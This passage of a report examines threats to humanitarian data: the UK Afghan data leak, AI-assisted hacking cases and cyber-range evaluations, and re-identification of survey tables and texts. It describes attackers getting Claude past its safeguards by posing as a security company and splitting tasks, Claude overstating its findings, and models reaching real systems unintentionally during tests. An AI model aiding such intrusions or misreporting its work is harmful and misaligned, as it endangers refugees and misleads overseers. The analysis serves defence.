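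In 2016, five years before the takeover, insurgents hijacked a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out Afghan soldiers. Rimmer gives no example of the Taliban finding someone through a fingerprint or iris scan after August 2021. Press reports that year said the Taliban had also seized portable scanners from US forces, but Rimmer does not discuss these devices. It is still reasonable to fear that the Taliban could find people this way. A fighter can learn whom to look for from a payroll list, but with a scanner connected to a database he can also identify a man at a checkpoint who has changed his name and thrown away his papers.

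### The British leak of Afghan applicants

In February 2022, an official at the British defence ministry sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It appeared to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces. Hidden data in the file covered more than 18,500 applications, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the advocacy group AfghanEvac's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people.

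The government then obtained a super-injunction, a court order that bans reporting on a matter and on the order itself. It lasted until July 2025, and the ministry told the people affected only on the day it ended. Like aid recipients, they had given details about themselves and their families to an organization they hoped would protect them.

In the official review, Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, concluded that the file was unlikely to add much to the dangers these people already faced. The Taliban already had the state's records, and neighbours usually knew who had worked with foreigners. He thought that by 2025 the Taliban were mainly pursuing people who currently threatened their rule. Rimmer called the file a "piece of a puzzle" rather than a "smoking gun", and found no clear evidence that the Taliban had it.

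The High Court relied on Rimmer's review when it lifted the super-injunction. The court summarised Rimmer as finding that the Taliban "likely already possess the key information in the dataset" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025). Rimmer's point was that the Taliban could get much of the same information elsewhere, not that they had the file.

The charity Refugee Legal Support and the academics Sara de Jong and Victoria Canning surveyed 350 Afghans about the UK Ministry of Defence data leak and submitted the results to Parliament. The ministry had notified 231 of the respondents that they were affected. According to University of York's *New research reveals human cost of Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* (2025), 49 of those 231 (21%) said that a relative or colleague had been killed as a direct result. Two hundred (87%) reported risks to themselves or threats to their families, ranging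 from house searches to extreme violence. More than 40% reported direct death threats, according to Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach*.

The two findings are compatible in principle. An added one-in-a-thousand risk of death would be small for each person, but across the roughly 18,800 main applicants it would mean about 19 deaths, not counting their families. Both sources also have weaknesses that could make their findings quite inaccurate.

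The figure of 49 is the number of respondents who reported a death. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) reported it as "49 Deaths Confirmed" in a headline, but nobody has confirmed the deaths. The true number could be lower, because several people may have reported the same colleague, or higher, because one person may have lost several relatives. The University of York does not say how the team recruited respondents. If they came through charities that help Afghans in trouble, people who had suffered most would be overrepresented. De Jong chairs a charity for Afghan interpreters, as she told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), which gives her unusual access to the people affected and a stake in the result.

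A bigger problem is that respondents may not have known why someone died. Most learned about the leak in July 2025 and probably reinterpreted earlier killings in light of it. Rimmer quotes a figure from the Afghan human-rights group Rawadari, which documented 91 extrajudicial killings among former government employees and their families in 2024. If the survey's 49 reports were all separate deaths caused by the leak, that would be a large number by comparison, even spread over three years. Either Rawadari misses many killings, which is quite possible, or some of the reports describe the same death or deaths with other causes. The survey could also miss deaths, because people who are dead, in prison or hiding without a phone could not respond.

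Rimmer's review has different problems. He describes his evidence as "often anecdotal". The super-injunction prevented him from telling some interviewees about the leak, so he could hardly ask them whether it had harmed anyone. His list of interviewees includes Afghans already in Britain, but no applicants still in Afghanistan. When MPs asked whether he had spoken to a representative sample, he said it was "impossible to say", according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). One source, "Person A", told him that the Taliban were killing people in a campaign of retribution and had a unit that hunted Afghan special forces linked to Britain. Rimmer took this seriously, but could not corroborate it and accepted the majority view.

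Rimmer's argument from existing data is also weaker for some applicants than for others. It works well for soldiers on the Afghan state's payroll, but the drivers, mechanics and interpreters employed by British forces may not appear in payroll records. Rimmer told MPs that the Taliban had plenty of information on people who supported foreign forces, but he did not analyse the risk group by group. An application from 2021 or 2022 might give a newer phone number than an old payroll file. More than 15,700 of the applicants had been turned down as ineligible. Rimmer thinks that neighbours would know if one of them had invented a link to Britain, but a Taliban officer from another province might not.

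The Defence Committee heard more evidence of continued targeting than Rimmer had. According to AfghanEvac, the committee found his review coherent and independent but not conclusive about the risk, and said it was not well placed to judge whether he was right. That seems fair, because Rimmer makes a good case that the Taliban could have found many of these people without the leak, while the survey is good evidence that many applicants and their families have faced threats and violence. Neither shows how many people died because of the file, and it would be a mistake to assume that nobody did.

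### Why harm is so hard to prove

Suppose the Taliban arrest a former interpreter at his cousin's house. They may have found his name in the leaked file, but a neighbour could have informed on him, or they could have seen an old photograph on Facebook. Afghans in Britain told Rimmer that social media was a primary way of finding people. The Taliban may also have combined sources, using the leaked file only to confirm what an informer had told them. Even the interpreter will not know how they found him unless an interrogator quotes a detail that appeared in only one source.

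Comparing groups can avoid part of this problem. Applications stayed open until July 2025, so thousands of people probably applied after the ministry sent the file and are not in it. The ministry could compare killings and arrests among these later applicants with those among earlier applicants who had similar jobs in the same provinces. The comparison would be imperfect, because the people in most danger may have applied first. Britain had also moved 16,156 people affected by the leak to safety by May 2025, which must have reduced the harm to that group. The survey researchers could make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Their sample included 119 people whom the ministry had not notified, and they could compare how often these people and the notified respondents reported house searches, whatever the cause.

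Without such work, "no evidence of misuse" may only mean that nobody could look. Rimmer heard reports that the Taliban took people's phones before beating them, to stop them filming the abuse, and returned the phones afterwards. The Taliban have also crushed the Afghan press. Human-rights groups still record killings, but can rarely establish the motive. The super-injunction made misuse even harder to detect, because for nearly two years the people best placed to notice a pattern did not know about the leak. They also lost the chance to protect themselves earlier, for example by hiding their social media profiles.

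### Protection against handover and seizure

Better defences against intrusion would not have changed any of these cases. Patches, two-factor authentication and monitoring keep out unauthorised users, but Bangladesh had a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR, the British official was allowed to open the spreadsheet, and the Taliban became the government that ran the ministries. Encryption is little help against seizure, since people who take over a ministry can usually force its staff to hand over the keys. The people who seized the data did not need AI either, because anyone can find a soldier in a payroll file by searching for his name.

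Protection against these routes depends on decisions made much earlier about what data to collect and who gets a copy. The Afghan units that burned their papers in 2021 acted too late, because other copies existed in places they did not control. In Bangladesh, Human Rights Watch wanted UNHCR to keep registration for aid separate from checks on who could return, and to share data with Myanmar only for people who had confirmed they wanted to go back. When UNHCR interviewed the refugees whom Myanmar had cleared, almost all said they did not want to return, so under that rule Myanmar would probably have received only a small fraction of the 830,000 names. But Bangladesh wanted the data for returns. Had the rule applied, it might have registered the refugees without UNHCR, leaving the agency with less say over what happened to them.

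## AI-assisted hacking: investigated attacks and controlled tests

Myanmar obtained its records through a data-sharing agreement and the Taliban obtained theirs by military force, so neither needed to hack. Attackers without such access must break in, and breaking into a reasonably secure network used to take skilled people days or weeks. AI models can now do much of this work. The evidence comes from attacks that companies and governments have investigated, and from tests in which researchers gave models a simulated network to attack.

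### Stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually start by finding a target, such as a public registration portal. They then look for a flaw, like a software error or an exposed password, and use it to get into a first machine. From there they spread to other machines, collecting login details on the way, until they reach the data they want. Finally, they sort through the files and copy out what is useful.

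AI can speed up all of these stages. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, lists AI use from reconnaissance to the removal of data in one espionage campaign of September 2025. In the early stages, much of the gain comes from using a model to check thousands of systems for the same careless mistake. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

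Spreading is harder to automate because the attacker must complete dozens of steps in the right order and recover when one fails. Models were fairly poor at this until 2026.

Sorting stolen data matters a great deal in the humanitarian context. For example, a language model could pick out every mention of a deserter in stolen tracing files. Attackers can do this on their own computers, so it can continue long after the aid organization has closed the breach.

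The National Cyber Security Centre, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals. AI probably makes more difference to a militia or trafficking gang that could never have hired people able to steal tracing files than to a large intelligence service that already employs such people.

### Attacks that investigators have described

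In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave an early detailed account of AI-assisted hacking by a criminal. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He or she threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped to break into the networks and choose which files to take. It also analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic thought that such an operation would otherwise have needed a team.

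Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators split the attacks into small tasks and pretended to be a security company doing defensive tests.

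Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much the group could have achieved without its human experts. They built the system, picked the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, made four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings, and sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The need to check its results slowed the attackers down. Defenders can't count on such mistakes continuing, since the models involved are now more than a year old.

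On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many of the attackers use what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a model run hacking tools and use the results to choose the next step. Their developers originally meant them for red teams, the testers an organization hires to attack it. Martin reports that attackers apparently used one such framework, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

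The NCSC said that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack. The frameworks do the same things faster and more thoroughly, at little cost. They are also noisy, so anyone monitoring for attacks can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that future versions may be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, at the time of the NCSC's annual report, software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have attempted anyway, or the rise may have been too recent to show up in the earlier assessment.

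DoorDash, the largest food-delivery app in the US, disclosed in early December that hackers had used AI tools to steal customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had discovered the attack in November, shut the hackers out and patched the affected system. *DoorDash says AI tools used to steal user data* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company did not explain which AI tools the hackers had used, and did not know who they were or what they wanted. *DoorDash says hackers used AI to break into its systems* (Sharma, 2026) quotes the company describing the tools as "automated". The same week, the organization that runs the SAT, a US college entrance exam, also blamed "sophisticated AI tools" for an incident.

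These accounts mostly come from AI companies and victims, and both have reasons to slant them. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attackers had unusually powerful tools. DoorDash's statement is weak evidence of what AI contributed because the company has published nothing that would let an outsider check it. Anthropic's reports are better evidence because the company could see the instructions that attackers gave Claude and what Claude did with them. Anthropic benefits from looking vigilant and from its models looking powerful, but reporting that its product broke into other people's networks can also embarrass it.

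The NCSC has less of a commercial stake, but has not said how many AI-assisted attacks it knows of. When attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what they did, so the published cases probably overrepresent attackers who used commercial services and got caught. None of these accounts describes an attack on an aid organization.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, which no one had intended. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

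### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests don't rely on someone's account of an attack, because the testers know exactly what the model did. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run the most informative series of these tests. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help.

One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The AI Security Institute built a chain of weaknesses into it, and a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best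 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial systems, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

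The institute needed a harder range, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves a dedicated workstation for administrators and runs automated protection on its machines. Most importantly, the institute did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details, and received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section, as Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

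The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, though the institute thinks it might have with more time or different instructions.

| Model | Range | Complete successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
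| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Some headlines instead used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it makes little sense to compare those five hours with the five months spent building the test, because building a test and passing it are different tasks.

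The way the models got in is more worrying than their speed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Fixing known vulnerabilities stops attackers who can only reuse known methods, but attackers who can do original research may still get in.

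A second evaluator, Irregular, also found that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% for the "easy" ones and from 17% to 39% for the "hard" ones. The difficulty labels look rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

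### What the test conditions mean for a small aid organization

The institute attached many caveats to the Zero Energy result. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than the testers intended. The range was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Most of these caveats are more reassuring for a large bank than for a charity with 40 staff, a registration database and a part-time IT contractor.

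Zero Energy's automated protection ran throughout, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. That would be unrealistic in a test of a bank's security, but a small charity may well have nobody to do this either. Even the ICRC took 70 days to discover its intruders, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit between 6 p.m. on a Friday and 9:30 the next morning. A charity could pay an outside company to monitor its systems at night and on weekends, which is more worthwhile because current AI attacks are noisy.

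The extra starting access came from a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into internet-facing machines. The institute compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would do from the open internet, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately. But attackers often get a foothold. The intruders at Norad had 27 working accounts, and in that respect they began with more than the Astra models, which had no login details.

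The test was run with the safeguards switched off, so it is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched that version with tighter restrictions on hacking help, and keeps a more permissive one for approved security professionals, whom it still monitors. The restrictions should stop many attackers but will not stop all of them, since the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were.

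Other test conditions could have made the attack easier or harder than it would be against a real charity. Many small charities keep their email and files with a large cloud company, whose security team is far better than any the charity could afford. Zero Energy had no such provider, so the test cannot show how these charities would fare. It also had no staff who might open a deceptive message and none of the forgotten old systems that real organizations accumulate, both of which help attackers. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Testing in November with software that old put the defence at some disadvantage, but many real networks are further behind.

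The goal was also narrow, since the models had to gain administrative control but did not have to find the valuable records or copy them unnoticed. This limitation is less reassuring than it seems, because an administrator can usually open whatever the organization can.

The April result may matter more to a small aid organization than the December one, because many such organizations probably have networks like The Last Ones and few have one as secure as Zero Energy. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not conclude the same about well-defended systems.

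Small charities used to have some protection because they were not worth a week of a skilled attacker's time. Low-cost AI-assisted attacks could weaken that protection. At $168 per network, trying to break into 100 networks would cost about $17,000. This estimate leaves out the attacker's own time and assumes that the figure carries over from a simulation, which it may not. But a government that wanted lists of exiles could easily pay ten times as much.

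### How long defenders have

In the International Civil Society Centre's *An Open Letter from Civil Society Leaders*, leaders of dozens of civil-society and other organizations argue that defenders have a brief advantage. They describe a "Mythos Window" of 6 to 12 months to prepare before criminals get capabilities like those of Mythos Preview. The signatories, who include leaders from Sightsavers, World YWCA and Terre des hommes, want donors to fund digital security as a core cost, help organizations build skills, pay for shared defences and connect charities to the networks through which governments and companies exchange warnings.

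The letter gives no start date for the window. If it began with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would close between October 2026 and April 2027.

How long it lasts depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw the model later, and users can often remove the safeguards. People can use closed models only through the developer's own service. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026, at most about a month after the early end of the letter's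 range and possibly before it.

The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched closed models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it stalled at around step 11, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The institute cautions that it cannot predict from this result whether open-weight models will make the same jump, and it considers the evidence from its ranges weaker than that from its larger set of short tasks. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled.

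The attacks reported by the NCSC in November are a more direct test, and they suggest that the letter focused on the wrong threshold. Attackers were already combining ready-made frameworks with cheap open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones, to exploit old weaknesses. This does not seem to have required a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For an organization with an unpatched portal or passwords that leaked years ago, the time to prepare had arguably run out by September.

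An organization with good basic security has more time to prepare. The NCSC says that best practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Zero Energy followed many of those practices, and the Astra models still compromised it in every completed run, but criminals using cheap open-weight models presumably don't have models that capable yet. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, downloadable models of similar ability would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

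This is a rough extrapolation, and recent progress has been faster than such forecasts predicted. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

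A new capability takes roughly 6 to 12 months to spread, perhaps a little less. This period starts again with each new capability, so a charity that spends a year preparing for Mythos Preview will by then face much more capable AI.

### Using the same models for defence

The best counterargument is that defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws and fix them. Defenders also have advantages, such as access to the source code and permission to look for flaws.

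This is already happening on a large scale. Major software companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. Aid organizations benefit from this work without having AI themselves, if they install the updates. Attackers can also learn from each published fix where the flaw was, so organizations that delay updating, as the ICRC did in 2021, may end up worse off than before. The NCSC now wants organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A small charity can probably patch that quickly only by turning on automatic updates or leaving the job to a supplier.

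An aid organization has to look for flaws itself in software it has written or configured, such as a registration app, because suppliers' patches do not cover them. The AI Security Institute used several advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in the cloud systems of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. But it had engineering, security and cyber teams working on the search, and a staging version of the platform, a copy that staff can test without disturbing the real one.

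A small charity would find it hard to reproduce most of what made this work. Someone has to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, repair the flaw without breaking something else, and have the authority to take a system offline in the meantime. WFP allegedly received a warning about its Gaza app two days before the breach, which would mean the flaw had been found but not fixed in time.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent fails a hundred times, but a defender who lets an agent change a live registration system may stop a food distribution. Chismon thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This seems right for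 using AI to fix weaknesses, but it is a weaker objection to using AI only to find them, with a person deciding what to change.

An aid organization also has to keep its recipients' data away from the model that searches for flaws. It can fill the test copy with invented families. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines so that no data goes to an AI company, although such a model will miss some flaws that the best closed models would find.

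Outside help could fill part of the gap. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, offers free AI scanning to operators of critical infrastructure such as railways and hospitals, as Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads*. The signatories of the open letter want governments to recognise civil society as critical infrastructure too, which might make it easier for charities to get such offers. They also ask donors to pay for shared services. This is probably their most useful request, because one team that tests and repairs the registration software used by 50 charities would do more good than giving each charity a subscription to a model its staff have no time to use.

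## Re-identification experiments on survey tables and written records

Aid organizations share survey results so that others can see where people lack food, water or medicine, and they normally remove the names first. Once the results are published, an attacker can get them without hacking. Organizations also hold case notes, complaints and interview transcripts, which researchers or donors may ask to see. Removing names protects people only if many others fit the remaining details, or if the attacker has nothing to compare those details with.

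### How many people share a description

The usual measure for tables is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other records. In a 5-anonymous table, someone who knows a woman's age, sex and district of origin cannot narrow her down to fewer than five rows.

A table for a hypothetical camp of 40,000 residents lists each person's sex (2 values), age in years (80), district of origin (25) and household size (10). These details allow 2 × 80 × 25 × 10 = 40,000 combinations, an average of one person per combination. If each resident were equally likely to have any combination, independently of the others, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be (1 − 1/40,000)^39,999, or about 37%. Nearly 15,000 residents would therefore have a unique combination, although none of the four details is secret.

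An attacker can also guess at random among the people who share a cell. When two people share a cell, the guess is right half the time. Across the whole camp, an attacker who guessed this way would be right about 63% of the time.

Replacing the exact ages with 8 bands, the districts with 5 regions and the household sizes with 3 groups leaves 240 cells with an average of 167 people in each. Almost certainly nobody is alone in a cell, and a guess at which record is a given person's would be right about 0.6% of the time.

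Residents of real camps are not spread evenly across cells. This lowers the 37% in the detailed table, because many residents share common cells, but in the coarse table it exposes people whom an even spread would have hidden. Suppose only 40 of the 40,000 residents come from one of the five regions. Those 40 people are divided among 48 combinations of sex, age band and size group, so about 44% of them would be alone in their cell. The 40 may also be the minority that someone is looking for.

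A person can be unique in a survey without being unique in the camp. If the survey covers 2,000 residents, about 95% of them will be the only respondent in their cell of the detailed table. But roughly six in ten of those share the same characteristics with someone in the camp who wasn't surveyed, so an attacker who finds a matching row may have the wrong person. This protection disappears if the attacker knows who took part, as a neighbour might after seeing the interviewer visit, or has a list of everyone in the camp and can check for other matches.

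Even a k-anonymous table can reveal sensitive information about people. If all five widows from one village say that they have a son in the army, an attacker can learn this about any of them without knowing which row is hers.

### From the governor's medical record to a scaling law

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the Massachusetts governor's postal code, sex and date of birth to find his record in medical data that had no names. She later estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that a handful of film ratings could be enough to identify someone, by linking anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Both attacks required a second dataset with names in it, but not AI.

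The results of such experiments are hard to apply elsewhere, because a method that works on 100 people may fail on 100,000. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a model for predicting how "correctness", the share of people whom a method matches correctly, falls as the number of candidates grows. The model uses two numbers, one for how much information the known details carry on average and one for how common rare combinations of those details are. In the paper's example, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

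They tested the model on 476 curves from real and artificial data. When it predicted results for a population ten times larger than the one tested, its typical error was about 5 percentage points for ordinary tables and 10 for methods based on machine learning. An older rule of thumb used only the average amount of information and assumed an even spread, as the camp example does. In a separate test on 400 datasets, its error was almost eleven times as large as the new model's.

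The law suggests that some alarming laboratory results will not carry over to a whole country. But anyone who knows which camp a record comes from has perhaps 40,000 candidates to consider instead of millions. Rocher and colleagues also warn that a low average does not make a dataset safe, since an average of 5% still leaves some people identifiable. The University of Oxford's *Pioneering new mathematical model could help protect privacy* (2025) reports that de Montjoye wants the law to help organizations check whether they comply with data-protection rules. For an aid organization, the law is probably more useful for rejecting a release than for approving one.

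### Disclosure control and its cost

The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a platform on which aid organizations publish data. The Centre uses statistical disclosure control, methods for estimating and lowering the risk that someone can identify people in a table. The Centre's *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) divides the work into assessing the risk, reducing it and measuring how much information is lost as a result.

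Staff first imagine who might want to identify people and what that person would already know. They then choose the columns an attacker could match and estimate the risk with sdcMicro, a free program. Pouye and Sahlu, who describe the procedure, say the platform publishes a table only if its average risk is below 3%. The centre used to accept 5%. Staff also check that no single person has a particularly high risk.

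The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Step-by-Step Guide to SDC using sdcMicro* uses a practice table of 7,005 households with 70 columns. The guide classes seven of the columns as quasi-identifiers: district, household size, and the head of household's ethnic group, marital status, age, sex and disability. In the table, 46% of households have a unique combination of these seven details.

| Step | Estimated average risk | What users of the data lose |
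|---|---|---|
| Original table | 99.24% | Nothing |
| Ten-year age bands and household sizes in groups of five | 24.90% | Exact ages and household sizes |
| Deleting single values until every household matches at least two others | 3.93% | 13% of district names, 123 entries for ethnic group and a few other values |

The first figure cannot be right. Households that share all seven details are indistinguishable, so even an attacker who knew everyone in the table could correctly identify at most about 68% of the households. The error probably comes from the survey weights. Each weight should be the number of households that a surveyed household represents, so it should be at least 1, but some weights in the practice table are lower. Overstating the risk is safer than understating it, but the precise percentage is still misleading.

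The loss of detail falls mainly on minorities. Arab households make up 93% of the table, yet 122 of the 123 deleted entries for ethnic group belonged to other groups. All five Pamiri entries were deleted, so nobody could use the table to find out whether Pamiri households were getting enough food. The table still failed the centre's test at 3.93%, so the centre's staff would have to remove more detail or share the data in some other way.

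Between early 2018 and August 2019, the centre assessed 59 datasets and judged 38 too risky to publish. The contributors of 14 of these let the centre treat their data, which brought the risk in all 14 down to the centre's limit. Only 5 were then published. The other 9, and the 24 whose contributors declined treatment, were removed from the platform or shared only with selected users.

Subject experts can sometimes help protect privacy without removing details that analysts need. UNHCR would normally have grouped ages into bands before publishing its nutrition surveys, but nutritionists need a child's age in months to assess malnutrition. UNHCR therefore kept the ages and removed the birth and survey dates, which lowered the re-identification risk to a level it accepted.

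The procedure has other limits. The 3% rule applies to an average, so a table of 7,005 households could pass with about 200 expected identifications. The estimate also depends on guessing what attackers know. In the practice table, 63 columns do not count as quasi-identifiers, but a neighbour might know several of those answers. The centre says the methods are not specifically designed to stop inferential disclosure, which means using the data to guess something about a person more accurately. The centre's user research in 2019 also found that many organizations lack the staff for this work (Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Learn how to conduct a disclosure risk assessment*).

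AI makes little difference to matching two tidy tables, which ordinary software has done for decades. But many surveys have a free-text column, and most written records aren't divided into columns, so a reader has to pick out the details that a table would list separately.

### Identifying people from what they write

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can work out who wrote something. They first gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and let it search the web. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, so its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers estimate the same work could take a human investigator hours.

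To find out where this ability comes from, they built a system with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises facts such as job, city and hobbies.
2. **Search.** The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people have similar lists, and finds the closest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the best candidates with the target and picks one, or none.
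4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match, so the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They required 99% precision and measured recall, the share of true matches that the system finds. A method modelled on the Netflix attack found 0.1%. Searching with the language model's summaries found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning stage, in which a model weighs up a shortlist of candidates.

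These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary person. To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they chose forum users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed the names and links. People who publish their identity have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most.

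The agent did worse on other groups. It named 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice on the discussion site Reddit, many of whom wrote about their work in general terms. In another test, the system tried to match people's comments in one film forum to their comments in others. With 90% of its matches correct, it found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A ten-page interview is therefore probably much easier to trace to a person than a two-line complaint.

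The test closest to humanitarian work used interviews. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent the interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It appeared to identify nine of them and made two other claims that the transcripts contradicted. The nine identifications are uncertain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

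The rate of nine out of 33 comes from unusually easy targets. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that held up in repeated runs, or 3.4%. Scientists were again easier to find than other workers. The 3.4% rate is probably the better estimate for a mixed group of professionals, though the identities behind it were not confirmed either.

### When few targets have a match

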